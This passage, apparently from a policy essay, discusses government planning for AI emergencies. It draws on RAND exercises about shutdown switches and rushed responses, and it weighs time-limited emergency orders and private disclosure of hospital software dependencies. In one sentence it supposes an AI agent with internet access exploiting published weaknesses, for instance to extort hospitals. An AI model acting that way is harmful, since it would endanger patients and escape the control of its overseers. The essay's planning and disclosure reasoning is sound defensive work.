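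Players in two of RAND's four groups raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed putting shutdown switches in many products. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players who thought that the first country to develop highly capable AI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a response that bypassed normal government procedures. People in a hurry tend to skip safeguards, so officials should agree on those beforehand too. The thresholds that the European officials wanted would help, since they would also define when ministers may not act. An order could expire after ten days unless a court or legislature renewed it. The hospital should still have a rota, because it would be cruel to keep patients at risk in order to restrain a government.

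Publishing the gaps is riskier than it was for pandemics, because criminals or an AI agent with internet access could exploit them. A list of hospitals that can't function without one scheduling service would help anyone planning to extort money from them. Software companies already have a decent practice, which OpenAI and Brotli's maintainers followed, of reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing it only after the fix is released.

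This works when the fix takes weeks, but it works badly for the two-year training programme, because two years of secrecy would hide the delay from patients and the hospitals' own boards. The group could publish the owner, the deadline and the date of the next test immediately, and withhold the hospitals' names and how many staff it lacks until it passes the retest.
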